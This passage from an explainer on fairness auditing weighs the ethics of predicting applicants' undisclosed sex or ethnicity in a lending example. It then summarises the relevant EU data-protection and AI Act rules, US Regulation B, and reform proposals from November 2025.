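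The researchers who build these methods share some of this concern. Awasthi and colleagues warned about misgendering people and about audit tools being used for other purposes. Kenfack and colleagues offered FairDSR's uncertain variant because of the ethical risks of inference. *Co-designing for Compliance* adds that an attribute classifier can leak sensitive information through its parameters if the organisation does not protect them.

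Not predicting missing group memberships can also hide unfair treatment. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a model used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell. In the loan example, a lender that respected every refusal to disclose gender would compare 400 men with 100 women and learn nothing about how it treats the other 90% of women.

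One compromise is to use predicted groups only for auditing. A wrong guess then changes an estimated gap slightly but does not affect how the lender trains its task classifier. A probability-weighted estimate needs only totals, so the lender can delete the individual probabilities after adding them up and never record anyone as a man or a woman. This limits the harm from misgendering, but an applicant may still object to the inference itself. The compromise also depends on the lender using the predictions only for auditing.

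Another option is to assign no group to people whose group is uncertain. This avoids the guesses most likely to be wrong, but the classifier still infers people's groups. It also doesn't protect people who withhold their group but are easy to predict, such as a woman in a mostly female occupation who doesn't disclose her sex. When groups disclose at different rates, this option may not even prevent confident misgendering. In the loan example, the classifier was 96% sure that the 90 unlabelled women in construction were men.

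A lender could also predict groups only for people who were never asked, and not for those who declined to answer. This respects explicit refusals but leaves a gap in the audit, which the lender can report by publishing how many people refused.

### What the law allows

EU and US authorities both proposed changes to the relevant rules in November 2025, so a lender has to check which rules are now in force.

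The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion and certain other characteristics, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal these characteristics indirectly, so it probably covers ethnicity predicted from a surname. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who declined to state their ethnicity has not given that consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, but predicted sex is still personal data, so the lender needs a legal basis for processing it and must keep it accurate.

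Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process the protected categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would extend the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, and would delay the high-risk rules for credit and recruitment until December 2027 at the latest.

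In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex. It makes exceptions for certain self-tests and for home loans, where lenders must ask so that discrimination can be monitored. If a home-loan applicant declines to answer in person, the lender must infer ethnicity, race and sex from appearance or surname as far as possible, and record them.

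Regulation B also bars lenders from considering sex, or an applicant's refusal to state it, in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits it. Training a lending model with a fairness constraint based on predicted sex might therefore violate the rule, even if the finished model doesn't use the prediction as an input. Regulators have themselves used predicted race, but to look for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's proposal of November 2025 would end liability under the regulation for neutral policies that have unequal effects. Deliberate discrimination would remain illegal, but lenders would have less legal reason to measure gaps between groups.
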